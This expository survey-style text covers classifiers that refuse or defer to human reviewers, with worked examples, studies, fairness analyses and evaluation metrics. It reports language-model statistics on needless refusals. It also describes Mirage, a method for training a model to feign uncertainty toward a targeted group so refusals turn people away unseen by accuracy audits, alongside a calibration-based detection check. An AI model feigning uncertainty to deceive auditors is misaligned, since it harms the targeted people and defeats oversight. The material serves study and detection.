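Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive a better ranking from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Their ideal refusal score for a case x is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x)/p_w(x)

where p_c describes how common such cases are among those the classifier gets right, and p_w how common they are among those it gets wrong. Among all rules that refuse the same share of right answers, the rule that refuses the cases with the lowest ratios lets through the fewest wrong ones.

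The true ratio is unknown, so Heng and Soh approximate it with distances. One of their scores compares a new case's distance from the training cases the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. They also combine this score with an existing one, the gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs. They tested the scores on mixtures of ordinary and altered cases, such as photographs with sketches or corrupted images. In the table, 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means no better than refusing at random.

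| Refusal score | Images, CLIP model | Images, EVA model | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Gap between the two highest outputs | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Distance to right and wrong training cases | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Gap and distance combined | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

On images, the combined score was much better than the highest class probability, but the gap alone accounts for most of the improvement and takes no extra computation. On product reviews, the combination hardly helped. None of these tests used patients or borrowers. The distance score also cannot fully replace a detector of unfamiliar cases. If a case is about equally far from the right and the wrong training cases, its score is near zero however far away it is, so whether the program refuses it depends on the threshold.

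Even with a better refusal score, a classifier can exceed the error limit it was set to meet when the cases change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested refusal scores for a small language model under nine kinds of shift, with a limit of 10% on the error rate among decided cases. The error rate exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests when the score was the highest class probability, and in 5 when the score was trained to predict the model's mistakes. On a larger model the counts were 5 and 3, so the trained score helped most where the ordinary confidence score was poor.

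Under severe shift, refusing the least confident cases can stop improving accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images and had each model refuse the 10% of images it was least confident about. The gain in accuracy fell to zero as the images became more corrupted, and refusals made the most overconfident models less accurate. The models' confidence also did not reveal that the images had changed. A hospital or lender that relies on such refusals therefore needs an outside check, such as a regular sample of recent cases with known outcomes.

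## What happens to the refused case

A classifier that refuses a case usually leaves it to a doctor, a loan officer or some other reviewer. Under Chow's rule, the classifier refuses whenever it is too unsure, even if the reviewer would do no better.

### Refusing only where the reviewer does better

Learning to defer is a way of training a classifier to pass on the cases that the reviewer is likely to handle better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as a single cost for the classifier and the reviewer together, which training should make as small as possible:

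L(h, r) = E[ℓ(X, Y, h(X)) · 1{r(X) = 0} + ℓ_exp(X, Y, M) · 1{r(X) = 1}]

For a case X with true class Y, h(X) is the classifier's answer and M is the reviewer's. The function r equals 0 if the classifier decides and 1 if it defers, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Each case therefore costs either ℓ, the loss from the classifier's answer, or ℓ_exp, the loss from the reviewer's. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one nothing, L is the share of cases that the two get wrong between them. The best rule is then to defer when

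max_y P(Y = y | X = x) ≤ P(M = Y | X = x)

In words, the classifier defers if the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's own best answer. Refusal at a fixed cost is the special case in which ℓ_exp is a constant c, whatever the reviewer says. The two rules can disagree about the same patients:

| Patient | Classifier is right | Doctor is right | Refusal at a fixed cost of 0.2 | Learning to defer |
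|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | refuse | decide |
| B | 90% | 97% | decide | defer |

Patient A might have a blurred X-ray that the doctor can't read either, while patient B might have a sign that only the doctor can see, at the bedside. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a fee for the doctor's time, added to the loss from the doctor's errors. With a fee of 0.1, the loss for patient B would be 0.13 if the program deferred and 0.10 if it decided, so the program would keep both patients.

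To learn this rule, a program needs past cases with a known true class and the reviewer's own answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of classes and train the program to minimise, for each case,

−log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_defer(x)

where p_y and p_defer are the program's outputs for the true class and for deferring, and m is the reviewer's recorded answer. The second term counts only when the reviewer was right, so the program learns to defer on the kinds of case that the reviewer gets right. With enough data, its outputs become proportional to the class probabilities and to the reviewer's chance of being right. If the 90% for patient B is the probability of illness, the outputs are about 46% for "ill", 5% for "healthy" and 49% for "defer".

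A hospital could instead train a classifier on its own and add the comparison with the doctor afterwards, but Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. In their example, the reviewer handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to fit both groups. If it is trained alone, it fits neither. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it ignore the larger group, which goes to the reviewer anyway, and learn the smaller one well. This classifier would score lower on an ordinary accuracy test, but it and the reviewer together make fewer errors.

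Most institutions have more than one reviewer. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes the general problem, in which reviewers differ in ability and cost. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a program that learns which reviewer to ask, using three simulated reviewers built from people's labels for small photographs. On average, each reviewer was right only about 44% of the time. The answers the program got were right much more often, because it sent each image to a reviewer more likely to recognise it.

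*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for deferring a case depend on how many cases are already waiting, so the same case might go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but not on a busy one. The system also has to learn from reviewers' answers that arrive late and only for the cases it deferred.

### How people decide after a refusal

All of these methods need an estimate of how well the reviewer will do. This estimate usually comes from people who worked without a machine, on the assumption that they would decide the same way after a refusal.

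Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption by asking 198 online participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80 photographs, but what participants learned about this varied by photograph.

| What participants learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing about the model | 58.4% |
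| the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| the model's tentative answer | about 56.6% |
| both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues published. Knowing about the refusal helped participants, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully, but seeing the model's tentative answer made them less accurate. When the answer was wrong, participants who saw it without the deferral notice did 8.7 percentage points worse than those who saw neither, and when it was right they did only 5.1 points better. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so a right answer could help them less than a wrong one could mislead them.

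Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Across all the photographs it deferred on, it was right about 58% of the time. At that rate, the loss from seeing its answer would shrink from 1.8 points to about 0.7. People also found the deferred photographs hard. By comparison, volunteers who labelled the whole collection were right about 96% of the time, although they were different people and most of their photographs were easier.

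The clearest evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave each of 259 clinicians nine written cases to treat, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these at once. The clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw an AI model's estimates for all three causes. The other group saw only some of the estimates, with the rest replaced by a message that "the model defers to you".

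Jabbour and colleagues knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong estimate, along with a few right ones to make the system realistically imperfect. The table covers only decisions where the model's estimate was wrong or was one of those few right ones.

| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needless treatments (false positives) | Missed treatments (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
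| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI shows the estimate | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates prevented the additional needless treatments but none of the additional missed treatments. The invented costs used earlier were 100 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm. With those costs, if half of these decisions concern patients with the condition, the expected cost per decision is 17.5 without AI, 23.3 with the mostly wrong estimates and 23.1 after a refusal, so a nearly ideal refusal mechanism barely reduced the expected cost of the cases it refused.

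Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the refusal as a sign that the condition was absent, or the conditions with an estimate may have come to mind more easily. Either would be hard to prevent, because the clinicians had already ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", and the form already asked them to rate all three conditions, including any the AI had not estimated.

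Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had. This suggests training could help, but the clinicians who had used one were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the rise.

The contrast with the wildlife study may be due to differences in what the systems withheld. In Bondi's study, the model had only one question to answer, and participants either saw its answer or did not. The clinicians saw some answers but not others, and they may have read meaning into the missing ones. Medical systems that check for several diseases at once will often leave such gaps.

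Refusals can also change how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random and the advice was always appropriate, so any difference between the groups came from being refused, not from better advice. Participants who considered themselves financially expert accepted more of the advice from the adviser that sometimes abstained, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgment. Those who didn't consider themselves expert tended to accept less. Expertise was self-assessed, so the result may not carry over to professionals such as loan officers.

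Systems that learn to defer should be trained on reviewers' answers recorded under the conditions in which the reviewers will work. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were right 62% of the time without AI and 55% of the time after the AI refused to decide. A program that is right 58% of the time on such decisions would defer if it used the 62% figure but keep the decision if it used the 55% figure.

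### What the reviewer can be told

A contradictory verdict from the JSM-method can come with its reasons, whereas the message "The model defers to you" gives a reviewer none. For applicant 12 in the credit table, the loan officer would see that borrowers 1, 2 and 4 had high salaries and were good risks, while borrowers 6 and 8 had only secondary education and were bad risks. The officer could also see that none of the five combined a high salary with secondary education, so the program has no earlier example of that combination.

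Where a case meets many hypotheses, Kwuida and Ignatov's Shapley values can rank the attributes by their effect on the verdict. For an applicant with n attributes, written g′, the value of attribute m is

φ_m = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the applicant's other attributes. The function v(S) equals 1 if S contains a positive hypothesis and no negative one, −1 if it contains a negative hypothesis and no positive one, and 0 otherwise. The formula amounts to adding the attributes one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that m makes.

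Applicant 12's high salary scores +1 because adding it raises v by 1 in every order. It moves v from 0 to 1 if added before his secondary education, and from −1 to 0 if added afterwards. His secondary education scores −1 by the same reasoning.

The officer learns no more from these scores than from the two hypotheses. The scores also leave out how many borrowers support each side (three against two). The ranking is more informative when hypotheses have several attributes. Applicant 11, for example, met two negative hypotheses. His secondary education scores −2/3 because it is enough by itself to meet one of them, while "man" and "low salary" score −1/6 each because it takes both to meet the other.

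When a verdict is undetermined, the scores don't help because they are all zero. A list of near misses would be more useful. If the officer could see applicant 10's two closest matches, he or she could consider whether the applicant's age or education matters more for this loan.

Kwuida and Ignatov report no test of whether any of this helps reviewers. It may not, since the tentative answers in the wildlife study made people less accurate. A list with reasons on both sides might mislead reviewers less than a single answer, or they might go with whichever side has more reasons. A lender could test this by giving loan officers old applications with known outcomes, some with the list and some without.

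### Refusals that help some groups more than others

Refusing the least certain cases can lower the overall error rate while raising it for some of the people the classifier decides. Suppose a classifier has decided 1,000 cases from each of two groups and then begins to refuse those below a confidence threshold:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without refusals | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20% |
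| Cases refused | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Errors among the refused cases | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Errors among the decided cases | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 260 of 800 (32.5%) | 18.2% |

The figures are invented, but researchers have found similar widening gaps in several real data sets. In group A, low confidence is a good sign of error, but in group B the classifier makes most of its mistakes with high confidence, so the threshold mainly removes cases it would have got right. Refusal tends to magnify an existing gap, and it has helped groups more evenly when the classifier was already about equally accurate for each.

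*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that refusal improves performance for every group if the classifier satisfies sufficiency, which roughly means that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. In the example, 90% confidence would have to mean 90% accuracy in group B as well.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that also refuses predictions that look unfair. It first searches for groups that the classifier treats differently from otherwise similar people. Black people with a master's degree would be such a group if the classifier predicted a low income for 90% of them but for only 40% of others with that degree. For each person in such a group, the program finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men,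 and the ten most similar outside it. If the shares with a good outcome in these two sets differ by more than 30 percentage points, it marks the prediction as unfair.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction looks fair | keep | refuse |
| Prediction looks unfair | refuse | reverse |

Lenders and colleagues reverse predictions that are both unfair and uncertain, because they think such predictions are probably wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of refusing, since the least certain predictions then lead automatically to the opposite decision. In their main tests, they limited these reversals by having the program refuse as many unfair predictions as its quota allowed.

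In a test on US census data, classifiers had to identify people with high incomes while refusing about 20% of cases. With one standard type of classifier, refusal without fairness checks raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, but the classifier missed fewer high earners among white men and more in other groups. The gap between white men and black women in the share of high earners missed reached 40 percentage points. With fairness checks, accuracy was 80% and the largest gap between groups was 20 points. On criminal records from Wisconsin, the checks did not reduce this classifier's accuracy, but they narrowed the gaps less.

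The reviewer also gets a reason for each refusal. In one example, the classifier predicted low incomes for two black women in management, although most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. The men compared with the second matched her on both, so a reviewer might overrule it. Lenders and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so we don't know whether real reviewers would make these decisions.

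Error rates among the decided cases also don't show who has to wait for a review, so a hospital or lender should count refusals by group. However, in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that gaps measured in small groups are often noise and recommends statistical tests in place of fixed limits. If a lender refuses to decide 15% of applications overall and 5 of 20 from one group, chance alone would produce a count that high about one time in six. If the group's count were 50 of 200, chance alone would very rarely produce it.

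### Refusal as a way to turn people away

An institution can also use a classifier's refusals to decide to avoid serving people it doesn't want. A lender that openly declines a group of applicants may attract a regulator's attention. If its classifier labels them "uncertain" instead, the lender can put them through a long, burdensome review until they give up.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, show that a lender could build such a program without making it less accurate. Their method, Mirage, trains the model normally on most people. For the targeted group, it trains the model to give the correct class a probability of only

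ε + (1 − ε)/C

where C is the number of classes and ε is a small number that the lender chooses. With two classes and an ε of 0.2, the correct class gets 60% and the other 40%. The model still favours the right answer, but any threshold above 60% makes it refuse.

A test of this change on credit data targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of applicants. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after, and accuracy within the targeted group stayed near 94%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

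The method can be detected because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The proposed check sorts reference cases into bands by the model's confidence, then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. If the model is about 60% confident in a band of cases, it should get about 60% of them right. In the credit test, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the affected band was 11 percentage points. The band also contained applicants about whom the model had good reason to be unsure, which presumably kept the gap from being larger.

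A lender could try to defeat the check by giving the auditor false confidence scores, or refuse to hand over a model it regards as a trade secret. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the scores come from its model without revealing how the model works. The proof took less than half a second per reference case for the credit model and over five minutes for a large image model.

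The check works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group, and an auditor may not know which group that is. A failed check also doesn't prove bad intent, because many models built in good faith are poorly calibrated.

Rule-based programs are open to a cruder version of the same abuse. Adding applicant 8 to the credit table changed applicant 12's verdict from positive to contradictory, so one invented default could have done the same. The model has no confidence scores to examine, so an auditor would have to check the loan records.

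A calibration check would also miss a lender whose program reports its uncertainty accurately but whose staff never review the applications it declines to decide. To detect this, a regulator would need to know how long those applicants wait in each group and how many of them eventually get a loan.

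## How refusals are weighed against wrong decisions

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. If it has to decide every case, it misses 20 ill patients and raises 90 false alarms. If it may refuse, it refers 200 patients to doctors, 30 of whom are ill. Among the other 800, it misses 5 ill patients and raises 30 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to calculate most of the measures that researchers use.

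| Result when the classifier may refuse | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Called ill | 65 | 30 |
| Referred | 30 | 170 |
| Called healthy | 5 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The classifier decides 800 cases, a coverage of 80%, and gets 35 of them wrong, a selective error of 4.4%. Its error rate is 11% when it has to decide every case.

### Three figures for sensitivity

A hospital also wants to know the test's sensitivity, which is the share of ill patients it detects. Without refusals this is 80 out of 100. With refusals, there are three ways to count:

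- Among the decided cases, the classifier detects 65 of 70 ill patients, or 92.9%.
- If refusals count as misses, it detects 65 of 100, or 65%.
- If doctors review the referred patients and miss 10% of the ill ones, they find another 27, and the hospital detects 92%.

The first figure leaves out the 30 ill patients about whom the classifier was least sure, so a manufacturer who compared it with a rival's 80% would be comparing easier patients with harder ones. The second shows what happens if nobody acts on the referrals. The third is the one a hospital needs, but it depends on the doctors as much as on the classifier. If they missed half of the ill patients referred to them, sensitivity would fall to 80%. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues missed 42% of the needed treatments after a refusal. At that rate the hospital would detect about 82% of ill patients, hardly more than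 the classifier detects without refusing.

### The total cost

In the earlier medical example, the penalty was 100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a referral. Suppose the doctors also wrongly flag 10% of the healthy patients they review.

| Source of cost | Classifier decides every case | Classifier may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's misses | 2,000 | 500 |
| Classifier's false alarms | 900 | 300 |
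| Referrals | 0 | 400 |
| Doctors' misses (3) | 0 | 300 |
| Doctors' false alarms (17) | 0 | 170 |
| Total | 2,900 | 1,670 |

Without the referral fees, the total with refusals is 1,270. The advantage therefore disappears when 200 referrals cost 1,630, or 8.15 each.

That limit is too generous, because the hospital has a better alternative than the original classifier. It could call all 200 doubtful patients ill without review, which would produce 5 misses and 200 false alarms at a cost of 2,500. Referral is cheaper only up to a price of 6.15. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) makes a similar comparison for eye screening. A program can eliminate misses simply by calling more patients ill, so zero misses doesn't show that its measure of uncertainty was useful. A fair comparison includes misses, false alarms and the doctors'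 workload.

### Measures that need no costs

Researchers often have no agreed figures for how bad each error or refusal is. For this situation, *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposes three measures, which Hendrickx and colleagues call prediction quality, rejection quality and combined quality. The last two require knowing how the classifier would have decided the cases it refused. If the same classifier produced both sets of results in the example, 15 of its 20 misses and 60 of its 90 false alarms were among the referred patients, so it would have been wrong about 75 of them and right about 125.

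| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality | accuracy among the decided cases | 765/800 = 95.6% |
| Rejection quality | ratio of wrong to right answers among the refused cases, divided by the same ratio among all cases | (75/125)/(110/890) = 4.85 |
| Combined quality | share of all cases that the classifier either decides correctly or refuses when it would have been wrong | (765 + 75)/1,000 = 84% |

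Prediction quality is 1 minus the selective error, so it too means little without the coverage. Rejection quality is 1 if the classifier refuses at random, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that it favours refusing very little. A classifier that refused only one patient, whom it would have misclassified, would get an infinite score.

Combined quality covers every case. As *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) interprets it, a classifier with a score of 84% makes as many correct decisions as one that never refuses and is right 84% of the time. By this measure, refusing makes the classifier in the example worse, since its accuracy without refusals is 89%, even though refusing cut the total cost by 42%.

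The two results differ because combined quality counts withholding a right answer as no better than giving a wrong one. For any given classifier, this makes a refusal count as half an error, so refusing improves the score only if the classifier would have been wrong in more than half of the refused cases. Here it would have been wrong in 37.5% of them. In the hospital, a referral costs 4.35 on average, including the doctors' mistakes, while the classifier's errors would have cost 28 each. Combined quality therefore penalizes refusals much too heavily for this hospital.

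Some comparisons do hold at any price, provided that a refusal costs no more than an error. Condessa and colleagues identify three for two ways of refusing with the same classifier:

- If both refuse the same number of cases, the better one gives more right answers.
- If both give the same number of wrong answers, the better one refuses fewer cases.
- If both give the same number of right answers, the better one refuses more cases, because each additional refusal replaces an error.

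In other situations the choice can depend on the price of a refusal.

Rejection quality and combined quality don't suit the strict JSM-method, because it produces no prediction, even a withheld one, for applicants 10 and 12. A lender could calculate these measures only by using a second classifier's predictions for those applicants.

### Curves of error against coverage

Most statistical classifiers let the user move the refusal threshold, so a result at one threshold describes only that setting. Researchers therefore rank the test cases by the classifier's confidence and calculate the selective error for the top case, then for the top two, and so on until every case is included. Plotting these values gives a risk–coverage curve. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues plot much the same information as an error–reject curve, and others plot accuracy against the share of cases refused.

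Not every classifier has such a curve. The strict JSM-method has no confidence threshold, so it gives a single point. Some programs that learn to refuse during training must be completely retrained for each new point, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that a detailed curve can therefore take too much computing.

To compare whole curves, researchers often use the area under them. With n test cases, the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, is

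AURC = (1/n) Σ (number of errors among the j most confident cases)/j

where the sum runs over j from 1 to n. It is the average selective error over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Hendrickx and colleagues, however, use "AURC" for the area under the accuracy–reject curve, where higher is better. Calculated on the same cases in the same way, the two areas add up to 1, and a result of 0.05 under one definition is 0.95 under the other.

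Even under one definition, the area can depend on how it is calculated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) tests a program on five separate portions of its data and reports that the average of the five areas can differ appreciably from the area for all the cases pooled, because separately calibrated models give confidence scores on slightly different scales. Areas from different papers are therefore seldom safe to compare.

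An area also averages over levels of coverage that a hospital may never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that did best at 50–70% coverage and so had a favourable area, but did worse than another method at 80%. A hospital that wants to decide 80% of cases should choose the other method.

### The dispute over confident errors

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If a classifier's most confident answer is wrong, that error counts at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it raises the error rate sharply because few cases have been decided.

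Their alternative uses generalised risk, which is the number of errors among decided cases divided by the total number of cases. In the patient example this is 35 out of 1,000, or 3.5%, compared with a selective error of 4.4%. The area under the corresponding curve is called AUGRC.

An error's weight depends on G, the share of cases in which the classifier was less confident than in the one it got wrong. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that this weight is −ln(1 − G) in AURC. In AUGRC, the weight is G.

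| Share of cases with lower confidence | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |

These weights can make AURC prefer a classifier that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on ten cases:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the wrong answers, from most to least confident | 1st, 10th | 4th, 5th, 6th |
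| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has higher confidence | 50% | 43% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in a test on small photographs. The classifier with better accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC because of a handful of confident errors out of 446. They found that the photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the classifier may not have been at fault. Wrong diagnoses in hospital records could distort a medical comparison in the same way.

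AUGRC can also be calculated from two familiar quantities. If a is the accuracy without refusals, and q is the share of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one, then for a large test set

AUGRC = (1 − q) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In the patient example, a is 89%. AUGRC is 5.5% if the classifier's confidence is no better than random, 0.6% if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 2.1% if q is 85%. In the last case, averaged over all levels of coverage, 2.1% of all patients would get a wrong answer that the system lets through.

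When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the data sets.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) keep excess AURC instead of adopting the replacement in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, which tests programs that detect malicious Android apps. Excess AURC subtracts the area that the same answers would have if they were perfectly ranked. They keep it because it gives heavy weight to confident errors, which nobody reviews. Traub and colleagues object that the subtraction does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. Herzog and colleagues accept this and report detection performance alongside excess AURC. In their tests, the two measures ranked the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

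The choice between AURC and AUGRC depends on how the classifier will be used. If a hospital wants to automate only its clearest cases, an error at the top of the ranking is serious, and AURC's weights are reasonable. If it wants to automate most cases, AUGRC is a fairer measure. Once the hospital has chosen a threshold, it needs neither metric, because it can measure the selective error at that threshold directly, as Traub and colleagues recommend for particular applications.

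Both areas also fail to reflect how serious errors are if every error counts as 1. Suppose a second classifier also refuses 200 patients, but makes 30 misses and 5 false alarms on the rest. Its selective error is again 4.4%, but its errors cost 3,050 instead of 800. AUGRC can incorporate unequal costs, but Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider this only a partial answer in *UtilityBench* because Traub and colleagues did not test it on errors with widely varying consequences.

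Lei and colleagues built a test for language models with 15,000 questions, half of which a model ought to refuse because they lack information or rest on a false premise. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a needless refusal costs 2, and a wrong answer costs L, which varies from question to question. Other language models set L by judging which mistakes would have the worst consequences. If a question is answerable and the model has probability p of being right, it should answer when

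p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L)

This figure is 73% if the penalty for a mistake is 10 and 97% if it is 100. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but its overall score was slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735). It refused 62% of the questions it should have refused, while GPT-5 refused 80%. A more accurate model can therefore be worse at refusing. The scores are weaker evidence about unequal penalties, since the difference in refusals could explain the lower score even if all mistakes had the same penalty.

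### How evaluations mislead

A common mistake is to compare systems that decide different shares of cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that each of the usual summary figures implies a value for refusals. Accuracy over all cases (76.5% in the patient example) counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers (3.5%) counts it as a right one, and accuracy over the answered cases (95.6%) leaves it out. The paper proposes adjusting one system's threshold until both decide the same share of cases, and then comparing their errors.

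If refusals are not counted, almost any system can look accurate by deciding very few cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports a test on hospital records in which a program decided only 0.9% of cases and was right in 98.6% of those. When it decided every case, it was right in 34.8%.

Refusals also change the mix of cases that get decided. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares 18 ways of refusing on 44 data sets, including medical and financial ones. On seven of these data sets, one class made up at most a quarter of the cases. With a target of deciding 70% of cases, 11 of the 18 methods cut that class's share of the decided cases to less than half its original share. Always naming the common class would then be right more often on the decided cases than on the full set.

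The benchmark corrects for this by dividing the selective error by the error rate of a program that always names the more common class. In the patient example, calling everyone healthy would produce 100 errors and the classifier makes 110 without refusals, so the ratio is 1.1. Among the 800 decided cases, calling everyone healthy would produce 70 errors and the classifier makes 35, so the ratio is 0.5. The change in the mix of patients therefore explains only part of the improvement from refusing. But the ratio still ignores costs, which would total 10,000 if everyone were called healthy.

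No method in the benchmark was clearly best. A plain threshold on the highest class probability was among the top two on average, so anyone proposing a new method should at least compare it with this threshold.

Choosing the threshold on the test cases also makes a system look better than it is, as in the loan study by Masyutin and colleagues and the tumour study by Gandouz and colleagues. Using the training cases is no better, because a classifier is usually more confident about cases it has already seen. In one experiment in *SelectiveNet* (2019), a threshold meant to give 70% coverage gave only 60% on new images. The paper therefore sets the threshold on separate validation cases. Even then, coverage can fall slightly short. In the benchmark of 18 methods, coverage on two-class problems reached the target only 40% to 57% of the time, although it rarely fell short by more than a few percentage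 points.

Herzog and colleagues come closer to real use. At the start of each month they set the threshold from the previous six months' confidence scores, without knowing which answers had been right. They measured the result by the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Refusing lowered the F1 score among the decided apps for most of the programs they tested. Many of the refused cases were malicious apps that the program had correctly detected but was unsure about, and F1 falls when a correct detection disappears. A hospital could see the same effect if its classifier is unsure mainly about patients it would have correctly called ill.

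Test data can also omit the kinds of cases that later cause errors. Hendrickx and colleagues say that it must include examples of the kind of case the system is meant to refuse. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises image researchers for testing mainly on objects from new classes. Familiar objects that look different, as in images from a new scanner, can also cause errors. In the eye-screening study, one program's uncertainty scores did not reliably identify missed patients in a second collection of images. Testing on the first collection alone would not have revealed this.

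Adding unfamiliar cases is not enough without checking where the errors are. One program that Herzog and colleagues tested measures how far an app is from the typical members of each class, on the assumption that distant apps cause most errors. In their data, errors were concentrated among the apps that looked familiar, so the program would have refused the distant apps and accepted those more likely to be misclassified.

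Finally, a system that makes no errors on a few cases may still have a high error rate. If its true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest plausible error rate, about 3/n. A classifier that reaches a verdict on 30 patients without a mistake could have an error rate as high as about 10%. To show that its rate is below the 4.4% in the patient example, it would have to reach a verdict on about 68 patients without a mistake.

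The miss rate depends only on the ill patients, so a classifier that decides 800 cases with no misses might still miss up to 26% of ill patients if only 10 of those 800 were ill. Small numbers also make the low-coverage end of every risk–coverage curve uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) limits its main results to refusal rates of up to 50% and warns that results at higher rates are less robust because they rest on few cases.

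### Reporting inconclusive results

Medical researchers faced these problems before classifiers could refuse, because laboratory tests and scans can be inconclusive too. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) distinguishes uninterpretable results, such as a blurred scan, from intermediate ones, which lie between clearly positive and clearly negative. Intermediate results that leave the probability of disease unchanged are called indeterminate.

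In the patient example, the classifier refers 30% of the ill patients but only 19% of the healthy ones. A referral is therefore an intermediate result that raises a patient's probability of illness from 10% to 15%. Leaving out the referred patients would discard this information and make the test look better than it is.

According to Stahlmann and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency requires confirmatory trials to assess a test in the population that would receive it in practice. That population includes patients with inconclusive results, so a trial that excludes them may not represent it. Many studies still exclude them, including 40% of studies of one type of heart scan.

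*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with separate rows for positive, indeterminate and negative results, like the one at the start of this section. It also recommends a cautious "intention to diagnose" calculation, which counts every indeterminate result as an error.

| Treatment of the 200 referred patients | Sensitivity | Specificity (share of healthy patients called healthy) |
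|---|---|---|
| Left out | 92.9% | 95.9% |
| Counted as errors | 65.0% | 77.8% |
| Reviewed by doctors who are right 90% of the time | 92.0% | 94.8% |

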